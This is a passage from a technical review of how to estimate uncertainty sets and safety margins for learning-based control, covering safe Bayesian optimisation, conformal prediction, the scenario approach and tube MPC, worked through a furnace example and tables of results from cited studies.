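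Other methods avoid the norm. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2021) assumes that the curve is a random draw from the distribution the kernel describes. Fiedler and colleagues consider an earlier version of this approach unsuitable for strict safety requirements, where the guarantee has to hold for one fixed system. Conformal methods, which set the band's width from errors on held-out data, also avoid the norm but rely on other assumptions.

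### What happens when β is a guess

Fiedler and colleagues tested the rule of thumb on safe Bayesian optimisation, in which an algorithm tunes a controller by repeatedly trying a setting, measuring its performance and updating a Gaussian process to choose the next one. Every setting it tries must perform above a safety threshold. The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, starts from a setting known to be safe and moves only to settings where the lower edge of the band, combined with a limit on the curve's slope, guarantees performance above the threshold. The researchers knew of no earlier implementation that used a theoretically valid β. Published ones set it to 2, 3 or 4.

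They first checked how often the true curve leaves the band. They generated 100 random curves with a norm of exactly 10 and drew 10,000 sets of 100 noisy readings from each. With the rule of thumb β = 2, the true curve left the band at some point in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 datasets per curve. The standard deviation across curves was 3,882, close to the largest possible with that average, so the rule must have worked almost every time for many curves and failed most of the time for others.

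The failures follow from the formula, which makes β at least 10 for a norm of 10. The researchers used β = 2, which amounts to assuming that the norm is below 2. They also took all readings from one quarter of the range but checked the band over the whole of it. Far from the data, σ is close to 1, so the band extends only 2 above and below the estimate, while a curve with norm 10 can reach heights of up to 10. The failure rate depends on this choice of norm, and flatter curves would leave the band less often.

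The researchers then ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on one curve. With β = 2, 2,862 runs tried at least one unsafe setting. When they used the formula for β but set the norm bound to 2.5 instead of 10, 1,338 runs were unsafe. With the correct norm bound, none were. The curve was the worst of 100 that they tested, and the averages over all 100 are much lower:

| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst curve | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
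|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO (slope limit only) | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

Final performance is how far a run got from the safety threshold toward the best possible score, as a fraction of the whole distance. The researchers set δ, the limit on the failure rate, to 1%. With the norm bound of 2.5, the average failure rate of 0.859% is within that limit, but the rate on the worst curve is 13 times the limit. An engineer with one system does not know whether it resembles the average curve or the worst one.

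The table also shows that replacing β = 2 with the correct value, which makes the guarantee valid, lowers final performance by 6.3 percentage points. Doubling the norm bound to be on the safe side lowers it by another 5.8 points, and more than two thirds of the runs stop at the outset because the band is too wide for any new setting to pass the safety test. Choosing a very large bound therefore does not solve the problem of not knowing the norm. An engineer who cannot estimate the norm also cannot tell whether a bound of 20 is large enough to be safe.

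A correct norm bound does not guarantee safety either. Violations also occurred when the researchers used a length scale four times too long, which makes the learned curve too smooth.

### Limiting the slope instead

The last row of the table is the researchers' alternative, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO). It needs a maximum noise E and a Lipschitz constant L, which is an upper limit on how steeply performance can change with the settings. If a setting x scores y in a test, its true performance is at least y − E. At another setting x′, performance is then at least

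y − E − L · |x′ − x|

LoSBO tries x′ only if this value is above the threshold. For example, suppose a setting scores 8, the threshold is 5, the noise is at most 0.5 and L is 10. Every setting within (8 − 0.5 − 5) / 10 = 0.25 of it is then safe. If the assumptions are true, this guarantee holds with certainty, unlike SafeOpt's. The Gaussian process only helps to choose among the safe settings, so a bad value of β can slow the search without making it unsafe.

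LoSBO performed better than SafeOpt with the correct norm, and almost every run got started. But the test's assumption was correct, because the researchers calculated L from the true curve and added 10%, which nobody tuning a real machine can do. If the true L in the example were 20, the safe distance would be 0.125, and the algorithm could step twice as far as it should. Estimating L from trial runs first would be circular, because those runs would have to be safe too.

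L has the advantage that an engineer can interpret it. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest deriving it from physics or detailed simulations, and leave practitioners to judge whether the assumption is realistic in each case.

*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to several limits at once and used it to tune the steering controller of an Opel Astra on a test track. The car had to stay within two metres of its planned path. It also had to keep its turn rate below 0.2 radians per second after the researchers simulated a sudden one-metre error in its position. They chose the Lipschitz constants from expert knowledge and simulations, using 3 for the turn-rate limit in the simulation study and 1.5 on the car.

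The car violated neither limit. Tuning one parameter over 15 test runs improved tracking by 70% over a deliberately cautious starting point, and tuning three parameters over 13 runs improved it by 28% over a better starting point. These results are good evidence that the method is practical. The lack of violations is only weak evidence that the constants were right, because a version of SafeOpt with a heuristic band also caused no violations in 100 simulated runs of each experiment. During the drives, a communication fault gave the algorithm false measurements, and the guarantee does not cover measurement errors larger than the assumed noise bound.

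A slope limit can also provide the uncertainty set for a learned model of the furnace. Suppose the engineer no longer assumes that a is the same at every temperature or that it lies in the original range. She assumes only that the model's error changes by at most 0.2 per unit of temperature. Her two readings at a temperature of 0.8 limit the error there to 0.03 in either direction, so at a temperature of 1 it could be as large as 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.07. The margin becomes (0.07 + 0.05) / 0.5 = 0.24, and the furnace earns 76. With the same two readings and a constant a, it earned 82.5, so the weaker assumption lowers earnings by 6.5. Similar readings at 0.9 would reduce the margin to 0.2, but she would have to run the furnace closer to its limit to take them.

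## Estimating the uncertainty set from held-out prediction errors

The methods in the previous section depend on assumptions about noise or smoothness that the furnace's engineer may be unable to check. She could instead estimate the uncertainty set from her model's errors on data she did not use to fit it. This is the idea behind conformal prediction, which *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) traces to Vladimir Vovk and collaborators in the 1990s. The method gives a stated coverage for any model and any distribution of errors, provided that the test errors are representative of those the controller will meet later, a condition that the controller's own actions can violate.

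### Split conformal prediction

Bakhtiaridoust, Baumann and Deka (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction*, review the most practical version, split conformal prediction. It has four steps:

1. Divide the data into a training set and a calibration set, and fit the model to the training set only.
2. Compute a score for each of the n calibration points, usually the distance between the predicted and the actual next state.
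3. Sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the tolerated share of misses.
4. Use that score as the radius of the uncertainty set around every new prediction.

With 100 calibration points and 95% coverage, the position is 101 × 0.95 = 95.95, which rounds up to 96, so the radius is the 96th smallest error. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the new error. If all 101 errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new one is equally likely to have any of the 101 ranks. It is no larger than the 96th smallest calibration error in 96 cases out of 101, or 95.05%. Using the 95th smallest would give only 94.06%. This coverage doesn't depend on the quality of the model, but a poor model has larger errors and therefore a wider radius.

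At least 19 points are needed for 95% coverage, and with exactly 19 the radius is the largest error. With 18 points, the radius would have to be the 19th smallest error under the formula, which doesn't exist, so it is infinite.

For the furnace, the held-out error is x_next − (0.9x + u), which equals (a − 0.9)·x + w, the model's error plus the disturbance. A single radius therefore covers both, and the engineer can divide it by 1 − 0.5 to get a margin, as before.

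Her choice of score affects the size of that margin. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) warns that an interval of equal width on both sides of the prediction can be needlessly cautious. Suppose a is really 0.85 and she calibrates at a temperature of 0.8. The furnace then cools faster than the model predicts, so the errors lie between −0.09 and 0.01. The 95% radius for their absolute size is 0.085, which gives a margin of 0.17. But only upward errors can carry the furnace over its upper limit. 95% of the signed errors are below 0.005, which gives a margin of 0.01.

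### Covering a whole run

The margin formula is valid only if the radius holds at every step, but a 95% radius fails in about one step in 20. For a radius that holds at all 20 steps with 95% probability, the engineer can divide the 5% allowance equally, giving each step a 0.25% chance of failure. The radius is then the error at position (n + 1) × 0.9975 among the n sorted calibration errors. That position exists only if n is at least 399, and with exactly 399 points the radius is the largest error. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026), which controls systems through a learned model of camera images, divides its allowance this way.

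If the errors at different steps are independent, dividing the 5% allowance equally among 20 steps makes the margin barely larger than necessary, because the chance of at least one miss is still 4.9%. If the errors rise and fall together, the misses all occur in the same few runs, and the chance may be as low as 0.25%, a twentieth of what the engineer intended. The margin is then larger than her target requires, and the excess reduces performance.

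Scoring whole runs avoids the division. Each run gets one score, its largest error, and 19 runs are enough for 95% coverage. This saves little data, since 19 runs of 20 steps contain 380 steps. But it allows errors within a run to depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are exchangeable.

Another reason to score whole runs is that a controller may choose when to rely on its uncertainty set, and a guarantee for a fixed moment could fail at exactly the moments it chooses. *Koopman-Corrected DeePC with Conformal Safety Certificates for Transient Frequency Control* (2026) describes such a controller for a power grid. The score is therefore the largest error over all moments in a simulated run.

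Calafiore (2026), in *Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates*, measured how much unnecessary margin results from dividing the allowed failure probability among separate events. The simulated system had a position and a velocity, and the controller planned 15 steps ahead. The first tube divided a 5% allowance among 30 events, an excessive position error and an excessive velocity error at each step. The second used one score per run, the largest error after scaling each error by its typical size. Calafiore calibrated each design on 2,500 runs and tested it on 80,000 others. The parameter ρ sets how strongly the disturbances within a run depend on each other.

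| ρ | Runs leaving the tube, divided allowance | Runs leaving the tube, one score per run | Reduction in total tube width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.54% | 4.67% | 17.2% |
| 0.60 | 1.14% | 3.92% | 27.1% |
| 0.95 | 0.60% | 4.09% | 45.4% |

The effect on performance was much smaller. Calafiore first had to widen the narrower tube in places so that a plan would remain feasible when the controller moved it forward one step. At ρ = 0.85, the divided allowance then raised the closed-loop cost by only 0.7% in 40 runs, and a tube wide enough for every calibration run raised it by 3.3% in 20 runs. No run violated a limit. The planner found a safe plan from 407 of 475 starting states with the narrower tube and from 395 with the divided allowance. The size of an uncertainty set is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on performance, which also depends on how often the limits restrict the plan.

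Calafiore's certificate bounds the chance of leaving the tube at 4.71% for each plan. The controller makes a new plan at every step, so over the 35 steps of the performance test these bounds add up to more than 100%. For long operation, Calafiore suggests adding a fallback controller with a worst-case guarantee.

### Coverage is an average

The 95% coverage is partly an average over possible calibration sets, and any one set may contain unusually small errors by chance. Calafiore's theorem gives the exact distribution of the miss rate, the fraction of new errors that exceed the radius. If the radius is the 96th smallest of 100 errors, the miss rate averages 4.95%, but for one calibration set in 20 it exceeds 8.9%.

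An engineer who will keep one calibration set for the life of the controller needs a guarantee for that set. By the same theorem, at most 5% of new errors will exceed the largest of 59 calibration errors, with 95% confidence. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) uses a simpler correction, which raises the required quantile by √(ln(1/β)/2n), where β is the chance that the calibration set gives too small a bound. But this correction needs at least 600 points for the same 5% and 95% guarantee.

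Coverage is also an average over situations. If a car drives on ice 4% of the time, a radius that contains every error on dry road and none on ice has a coverage of 96%. More data with the same mix of conditions would not help, because the radius already meets its coverage target. The engineer could calibrate separately for ice, but she would need enough data from icy roads, and the car would have to detect when it is on ice.

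### How a controller invalidates its own calibration

Suppose the true value of a is 0.95 and the engineer's calibration data were recorded while cautious operators kept the furnace at 0.4. The errors there lie between −0.03 and 0.07, and 95% of them are at most 0.065 in size. She calculates a margin of 0.065 / 0.5 = 0.13 and sets the target at 0.87. Since the furnace retains more heat than her model predicts, its temperature averages about 0.97, and the errors at that temperature are larger. The radius of 0.065 covers only two thirds of them, and the furnace spends roughly 18% of its time above the limit.

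Statisticians call such a change in the data "distribution shift". Here the controller causes it, because the margin determines the target, which determines the temperature, which determines the errors. If the engineer recalibrates at the new temperature, the margin changes, which changes the temperature again.

The power-grid study had this problem too. It collected its calibration runs with the margin switched off, then operated the controller with the margin on. It acknowledges that exchangeability holds only approximately in the running system and uses the coverage measured there as a check. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) instead changes the controller in stages and bounds the shift each update can cause, so the guarantee carries over from one version to the next.

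No shift arises if the errors do not depend on the state. Calafiore points out that in a linear system with known dynamics, an engineer can replay past disturbances through the feedback loop and obtain the errors that would occur under any plan. The furnace's disturbance w does not depend on the state, but the model's error, (a − 0.9)·x, is proportional to it.

### Giving nearby data more weight

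Weighted conformal prediction counts some calibration points more than others. In the classical version, a point's weight is how often its state occurs in use divided by how often it occurred during calibration. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that these ratios are hard to estimate in systems with many variables, and that estimation errors void the guarantee.

Srinivasan and colleagues base the weights on distance instead. A calibration point at distance d from the planned state and input gets the weight ρ^d, where ρ is now a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. The planned point gets the weight 1, and its unknown error counts as infinite. The radius is the weighted quantile of these errors, and it is infinite if the planned point's share of the total weight is larger than α. They allow a 10% chance of failure over 15 steps, so α is 0.67% per step and the weights of the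 calibration points have to add up to at least 149 for the radius to be finite.

The coverage is then at least 1 − α minus a gap that grows with the difference between the error distributions at the planned point and at the calibration points. To bound the gap, the researchers assume that the error distribution changes gradually with the state and the input. The rate of change has the same role as the slope limit in the previous section, and data from the training region cannot establish that rate for other regions.

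The method combines these error sets with system level synthesis, which optimises a path and the feedback around it together. Inside the training region, a simulated car's prediction errors stayed within the sets at the intended rate. In another test, the car started and finished outside the training data, in a region where the researchers had altered its steering. The errors fell outside the sets at first, leaving the car less protected, and moved back inside as the controller added its own measurements to the calibration data. This took longer with 4,250 initial calibration points than with 2,250, presumably because the older points diluted the new ones.

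The researchers also simulated a quadcopter with 12 state variables. It had to avoid a sphere surrounded by a 20-centimetre shell. The training data included no points from this shell, where an additional downward acceleration acted on the quadcopter. The controller with the margin succeeded in eight of ten runs, and one of its two failures was numerical and caused no collision. MPC without a margin succeeded in four runs. The margin raised the average computing time per step from 63 to 222 milliseconds. The researchers had deliberately made the error sets less conservative for this test, and they suggest that the tube may need to widen faster.

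### Calibrating on the long-run distribution of states

Bakhtiaridoust and colleagues try to match the calibration data to the conditions of use from the start. Many systems settle into a long-run distribution of states called an invariant measure. If the state follows this distribution at one step, it also follows it at the next. So if the engineer draws independent calibration states from this distribution and the system starts in it, the one-step coverage holds at every later step. For a prediction k steps ahead, they multiply the radius by 1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1), where L is a limit on how much the model can amplify an error. The furnace's margin comes from the same kind of series.

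They tested the method on a simulated rotating system that receives a shock of size 3 during 2.2% of its cycle. Their linear model cannot predict the shock. The target coverage was 97.5%.

| Calibration data | Coverage | Standard deviation across repetitions (percentage points) | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent states from the long-run distribution | 97.5% | 0.2 | 0.125 |
| Independent states away from the shock | 95.4% | 0.2 | 0.020 |
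| Consecutive steps of one run, after it had settled | 92.5% | 7.1 | 0.813 |
| Consecutive steps of one run, before it had settled | 81.5% | 13.7 | 0.017 |

The method behind the 97.5% in the first row missed every shock in nearly all repetitions. Its radius averaged only 0.125, so it could have been large enough to contain errors near 3 in only a few percent of repetitions. In the rest, it still met its target because shocks occur in 2.2% of steps and the target allows misses in 2.5%.

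The same thing happened over five steps. The researchers' method covered all five steps in 89.1% of runs, with an average radius of 0.386, while scoring whole trajectories covered 97.5% of runs, with an average radius of 3.014. The researchers describe the larger radius as conservative. But about 11% of five-step runs contain a shock, almost exactly the share their method missed, so most of the extra radius is needed to cover the shocks.

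These tests used a system without a controller, so they do not show how much the sets would reduce performance. The researchers leave controlled systems to future work because changing the feedback policy can alter the long-run distribution and invalidate the calibration.

### Calibrating on whole planning problems

In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) treat a complete planning problem, with its obstacles, start and goal, as one calibration point. They solve each problem with the nominal model, execute the plan on the true system and record the largest distance between the planned and actual paths. They use the conformal quantile of these distances as the safety margin. On a new problem, the planner enlarges every obstacle and shrinks the goal region by this margin.

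In theory, the score for a problem is the largest deviation over every plan that solves it under the nominal model. These plans include the ones that also keep the margin, so adding the margin cannot lead to behaviour that the calibration left out. This removes the shift that the margin causes in the furnace. In practice, the researchers execute only ten plans per problem, and a plan they did not try may deviate further. The guarantee also requires future problems to come from the same distribution as the calibration problems. It is an average over problems, so the chance of success on a difficult map may be much lower.

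The tests used 100 calibration problems and 100 new ones, each with five randomly placed obstacles. One system was a simulated car that moved 5% to 20% more slowly than its model predicted, and the other was a simulated quadrotor with a learned model and random disturbances. Coverage exceeded the target at every level from 30% to 90%. With a target of 30%, about 80% of the quadrotor's plans reached the goal safely, and with a target of 90%, all of them did. Plans without a margin succeeded about 55% of the time.

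These success rates cover only the problems for which the planner found a plan with the margin, so they leave out those where the margin kept it from finding one. The planner found plans for fewer problems as the target rose.

### Correcting coverage during operation

Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the radius while the system runs. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, use the rule

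α_next = α + δ · (α_target − miss)

where miss is 1 if the latest error was larger than the radius and 0 otherwise, and δ sets the speed of adjustment. A lower α gives a larger radius. With a target of 2%, a miss lowers α by 0.98δ and a hit raises it by 0.02δ, so 49 hits cancel one miss. The adjustments balance only if 2% of the errors are misses.

This works without exchangeability, but it controls only the average over a long period, and each correction comes after a miss. A radius that was infinite for 98 steps and zero for the next two would also have a miss rate of 2%. Zhou and colleagues present their safety constraint as holding with a fixed probability at each step, which long-run coverage does not imply. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* observes that adaptive methods generally do not provide probabilistic guarantees for control.

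Zhou and colleagues used the adaptive radius in a safety filter for controllers that learn a system's dynamics from their own trials. They chose it because their fast approximation of a Gaussian process usually underestimates its uncertainty. They repeated each simulation 100 times and counted a run as safe if the system never left its safe set during training.

| System | No filter | Filter without a margin | Filter with the adaptive margin |
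|---|---|---|---|
| Cart balancing a pole | 0% safe | 19% safe | 100% safe |
| Quadrotor | 0% safe | 0% safe | 98% safe |

The margin clearly made the filter safer in these tests, but its effect on performance is unclear because the reward curves compare versions without the safety constraint. In a separate task, the quadrotor followed a figure-of-eight path more accurately with the full method than with a controller that had no filter. The two also used different learned models, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the margin either.

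### The scenario approach

In the scenario approach, an engineer collects N disturbances, finds the smallest set of a chosen shape that contains them all, and bounds the chance that a new disturbance falls outside it. The bound depends on N and on how many of the samples are needed to determine the set, but not on the distribution of the disturbances. The furnace's engineer could use the range between the lowest and the highest disturbance, which two samples determine. She would then need 93 samples to be 95% confident that at most 5% of new disturbances fall outside. If she used only the largest absolute disturbance, one sample would determine the set and she would need 59, the same number as for the largest conformal score. Calafiore's certificate for conformal tubes has the same mathematical form as this bound.

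*Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* (2023) applies the approach to systems with several variables. The required number of samples is

N ≥ (1/ε) · (e/(e − 1)) · (ln(1/γ) + d)

where ε is the tolerated chance of a miss, γ is the chance of an unlucky sample, d is the number of state variables and e is Euler's number, about 2.718. With two variables and γ = 0.5%, a miss rate of 5% takes 231 samples and a miss rate of 1% takes 1,155. As in the Gaussian-process formula, greater confidence is cheap.

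In 300 simulations, a car followed another without knowing how the car in front would accelerate. Its controller began with a learned disturbance set, which lay inside a larger set known to be safe, and enlarged it whenever a new disturbance fell outside. Each simulation started close to the edge of the region from which the controller could find a plan. With ten initial samples, 84% of the simulations satisfied all limits for 20 steps. With 100 or more, all of them did. The additional protection made the region smaller. At the same distance from the car in front, the starting relative speed fell from 6.84 with ten samples to 6.23 with 2,000.

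The bound requires independent samples from one distribution, and the controller needs an exact model of the system's linear dynamics. Disturbances calculated from past data with a wrong model would include the model's error. Samples from a cool furnace would then represent a hot one no better than conformal scores do.

### Choosing an estimator

The table compares these estimators with those from the previous section. Any minimum number of calibration points it gives is for 95% coverage.

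| Estimator | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Data needed | Outside the training data | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set membership | Known maximum disturbance and correct model form | Certain | Readings with varied inputs | Valid if the model form still holds | No model fits all the data |
| Least-squares region | Known noise strength, limit on parameter size, correct model form | Stated probability for the whole run | Varied inputs; four times as many readings halve the width | Valid if the model form still holds | Errors follow a pattern or are larger than the assumed noise |
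| Gaussian-process band | Norm bound, suitable kernel, known noise strength | Stated probability for all states at once | Readings near every important state | Widens up to a maximum that the norm bound sets | Held-out readings fall far outside the band |
| Slope limit | Maximum slope and maximum noise | Certain | Readings near the operating point | Widens steadily with distance | Two readings differ by more than the limits allow |
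| Split conformal | Exchangeable errors | Average over situations, one step at a time | At least 19 points | Same radius everywhere, no guarantee | Misses exceed the allowance |
| Conformal on whole runs | Exchangeable runs | Average over runs, all steps jointly | At least 19 runs | Same tube everywhere, no guarantee | Too many runs leave the tube |
| Weighted conformal | Error distribution changes gradually, at a known rate | Stated probability minus a gap | Enough data near each planned state | Can widen, but may miss errors at first | Misses cluster on entering a new region, or the radius becomes infinite |
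| Conformal on the long-run distribution | System has settled; independent calibration states | Average over the long-run distribution | At least 19 independent states | No guarantee during start-up or after a change of controller | States in use differ from the calibration states |
| Conformal on planning problems | Future problems resemble past ones | Average over problems, whole plan | At least 19 problems, with plans executed on the true system | No guarantee for new kinds of problem | Actual paths leave the margin too often |
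| Adaptive conformal | The controller can measure every error | Long-run average only | Continuous measurements | Widens after misses | Misses come in clusters |
| Scenario approach | Independent disturbances and known dynamics | Stated miss rate with stated confidence | 59 samples for a 5% miss rate at 95% confidence if one sample fixes the set, otherwise more | Same set everywhere; valid only if the disturbances keep their distribution | New disturbances often fall outside the set |

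## Turning the uncertainty set into a margin

The estimators in the last two sections bound the error of a single prediction. A planner predicts many steps ahead, so its margin requires a bound on how far accumulated errors could carry the system from the plan at each step. For the furnace, a geometric series gave this bound. With many variables, the calculation has the same parts, but the bounds become sets, and exact sets are usually too hard to compute. The approximation an engineer chooses therefore affects the margin even when the uncertainty set stays the same.

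### How errors grow along a plan

Suppose a learned model can amplify an existing error by 1.2 per step and adds a new error of at most 0.01 each time. After i steps the error is at most

0.01 · (1 + 1.2 + 1.2² + … + 1.2^(i−1))

This bound is 0.07 after 5 steps, 0.26 after 10 and 1.87 after 20. If the state has to stay between −1 and 1, the margin uses up the whole range by step 17, so no plan longer than that can satisfy the limits.

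The bound assumes that the controller applies the planned inputs without correcting for deviations. If feedback instead halves each deviation at each step, 0.5 replaces 1.2 in the series, and the error never exceeds 0.01 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.02, however long the plan is.

MPC corrects its errors by planning again at every step, but a margin calculated for a fixed sequence of inputs takes no account of those future corrections. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Closed-loop Model Predictive Control via System Level Synthesis*, call such open-loop planning overly conservative and sometimes infeasible, since one sequence of inputs has to suit every possible disturbance. They also point out that an arbitrarily small disturbance can destabilise some systems under MPC that ignores uncertainty, so leaving out the margin is no solution either. Most robust planners therefore include a feedback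 rule in the plan.

### From a tube to tightened limits

Let z be the planned state, v the planned input and e the deviation x − z. The controller applies

u = v + K·e

where K is the feedback gain, −0.4 for the furnace. The possible deviations after i steps form a set E_i, and placing E_i around the planned state at each step gives the tube. For the furnace these are the intervals calculated earlier, which reach 0.1 to either side after one step, 0.15 after two and eventually 0.2.

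The whole cross-section of the tube has to fit inside the permitted set X. The planned states for which it fits form the Pontryagin difference of the two sets:

X ⊖ E = { z : z + e lies in X for every e in E }

The centre of a round table in a rectangular room can reach every point of a smaller rectangle whose sides are one radius from the walls. This smaller rectangle is the difference, room ⊖ table. If the table is wider than the room, the difference is empty. For the furnace, [0, 1] ⊖ [−0.2, 0.2] = [0.2, 0.8].

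When the limits are straight lines or flat planes, each limit moves inward by the furthest distance that any deviation in E reaches towards it. A long, narrow cross-section therefore needs a wide margin only from the limits at its ends. For example, a car whose position is uncertain mainly along the road can still drive close to the kerb.

The input needs a margin too, because the feedback uses part of its permitted range U. The planned input therefore has to stay in U ⊖ KE. The furnace's feedback changes the heat by up to 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 in either direction, and holding a target of 0.8 takes a planned heat of 0.08, so the heater has to be able to supply anything from 0 to 0.16. If its maximum were 0.15, the planned heat would have to be at least 0.08 and at most 0.07, which is impossible. Feedback that removes the whole deviation at each step would halve the tube to 0.1, but it would reserve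 0.09 at each end of the heater's range instead of 0.08.

### Keeping a plan available at the next step

A plan may satisfy every tightened limit and still end in a state where a violation is unavoidable, like the race-track car heading for the boundary at top speed. The plan must therefore end in a terminal set, an invariant set in which a simple feedback rule keeps the system within the limits for every model and disturbance in the uncertainty set.

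With a suitable terminal set, a safe plan at one step guarantees a safe plan at the next, a property control theorists call recursive feasibility. The planner can take the rest of the old plan, shift it by the deviation that has just occurred and add one step of the terminal rule. The furnace's margins show why the shifted plan still fits. Two steps ahead, the original plan keeps a distance of 0.15 from the limit, made up of 0.1 for the error in the second step and 0.05 for what remains of the error in the first. Once the first step is over, its error has shifted the plan by at most 0.05, which leaves the margin of 0.1 that the next state needs.

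The argument requires the planner to treat errors consistently. *A Simple Robust MPC for Linear Systems with Parametric and Additive Uncertainty* (Bujarbaruah, Rosolia and colleagues, 2021) uses a quick, loose error bound along the plan and an exact description of the uncertainty for the terminal set, so the shifted plan, extended by one step of the terminal rule, may fail the looser test. The method restores the guarantee by solving a separate planning problem for every horizon length up to the maximum. If one of these problems has a solution at the start, at least one will have a solution at every later step.

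Some systems have no terminal set of the usual kind. *Computationally Efficient System Level Tube-MPC for Uncertain Systems* gives the example of a simulated vertical take-off aircraft with six state variables, errors of up to 5% in two parameters and wind gusts of up to 2 metres per second. The researchers could not compute a flat-sided terminal set for the uncertain aircraft, so they computed one for a substitute system that has only an additive disturbance, and let the planner adjust the set's size. Planning took a median of 720 milliseconds per step. When they recalculated the tube only every tenth step and replanned just the path in between, planning the path took 17 milliseconds and the average cost rose by 8%.

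### Errors that grow with the state

Unlike the disturbance, the furnace's model error, (a − 0.9)·x, grows with the temperature. An error in the assumed strength of the heater would likewise grow with the heat supplied. The simplest way to handle such errors is to add their largest possible effects to the disturbance and treat the total as a single larger disturbance. Bujarbaruah and colleagues write this lumped bound as

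total = ‖ΔA‖ · x_max + ‖ΔB‖ · u_max + w_max

where ΔA and ΔB are the errors in the model's state and input coefficients, and the double bars measure their size. For the furnace it gives 0.05 × 1 + 0 + 0.05 = 0.1, the figure behind the margin of 0.2.

The lumped bound assumes that the furnace is always as hot as it can be. A margin s that depends on the target z has to satisfy s = 0.5·s + 0.05·(z + s) + 0.05, because the hottest temperature in the tube is z + s. Solving for s gives

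s = (0.05·z + 0.05) / 0.45

At a target of 0.8 this is again 0.2, since the tube reaches the limit of 1. At a target of 0.4 it is 0.156, so the lumped bound makes the tube about 29% wider than necessary.

Lumping can also make a safe task look impossible. Suppose the model's error is at most 0.25 instead of 0.05, so a lies between 0.65 and 1.15. A value above 1 means the material heats itself, so suppose also that the engineer can cool the furnace. The lumped bound is then 0.3, and the margin is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The tube is symmetric, so the target must keep this margin from both limits. It would have to be at least 0.6 and at most 0.4, so the planner reports that the problem is infeasible.

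Yet a target of 0.4 is safe. With that target, the temperature follows

x_next = 0.2 + (a − 0.4)·x + w

where a − 0.4 lies between 0.25 and 0.75. If the temperature is at most 1, the next one is at most 0.2 + 0.75 + 0.05 = 1. If it is at least 0.2, the next one is at least 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.2. A furnace that starts between 0.2 and 1 therefore stays in that range. The upper margin of 0.6 is necessary, but the lower one only has to be 0.2, because the model's error is small when the furnace is cool.

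Resizing the tube doesn't help if it stays centred on the target. With an error of 0.25, the formula for s gives z + 0.2, so the bottom of the tube is at −0.2 for every target. The tube has to shift as well as change size, because the safe range from 0.2 to 1 is centred on 0.6, well above the target.

For model errors of up to 0.2, the lumped margin and the exact calculation allow the same highest target. Just above 0.2, the lumped margin rules out every target, although targets of nearly 0.5 are still safe. A test with modest uncertainty may therefore not reveal that lumping fails when uncertainty is larger.

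This may explain why published assessments of lumping differ. *Computationally Efficient System Level Tube-MPC for Uncertain Systems* describes lumping as typically conservative. Bujarbaruah and colleagues found little loss in an example with two state variables. Their controller could start from about 98% of the region that a tube method with an adjustable size could handle, and it solved all five of its planning problems in about a fifteenth of the time. They estimated the tube method's region from a grid of only 100 starting states, which makes that region look smaller than it is. They lumped the errors along the plan but used an exact terminal set, which they credit for much of the result.

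A compromise is to let the margin depend on the plan. In *Robust MPC for Linear Systems with Parametric and Additive Uncertainty* (2022), Bujarbaruah, Rosolia and colleagues move each limit inward by an amount that grows with the size of the planned states and inputs. They compute the growth rates before operation, so the planner only has to multiply and add. In their example, the resulting region was about 4% larger than that of the same type of tube method, and planning was 3 to 20 times as fast. If no new plan exists at some step, the controller keeps following the last one it found.

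They also use the fact that a wrong model usually stays wrong in the same way. Suppose an uncertainty set has 16 extreme models and the planner looks three steps ahead. If the true model is constant, there are 16 cases to check, rather than the 16³ = 4,096 sequences of extreme models there would be if it could change at every step.

### What each method optimises

With a fixed tube, the engineer chooses the feedback gain and computes the tube before operation. The planner then optimises only the path, so this method needs the least computation. However, the same gain is used in every situation, even when a different trade-off between a narrow tube and a small input reserve would be better.

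Other methods keep the tube's basic shape but let the planner move and resize each cross-section. The choice of shape can strongly affect whether the planner finds a plan. Chen and colleagues tried two shapes on a double integrator, a standard test system that behaves like a mass pushed along a line. With a square cross-section, the planner found no plan from their chosen starting state once the horizon exceeded seven steps. With a shape derived from the disturbances and the feedback, it still found plans at long horizons. At a horizon of ten steps, the planner using this second shape could start from nearly every state that any robust controller could handle.

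Disturbance feedback leaves the gain open. The planner chooses a separate response to every past disturbance at every later step:

u_i = v_i + M_i0·w_0 + M_i1·w_1 + … + M_i,i−1·w_(i−1)

This gives it much more freedom, but the number of coefficients M grows with the square of the horizon.

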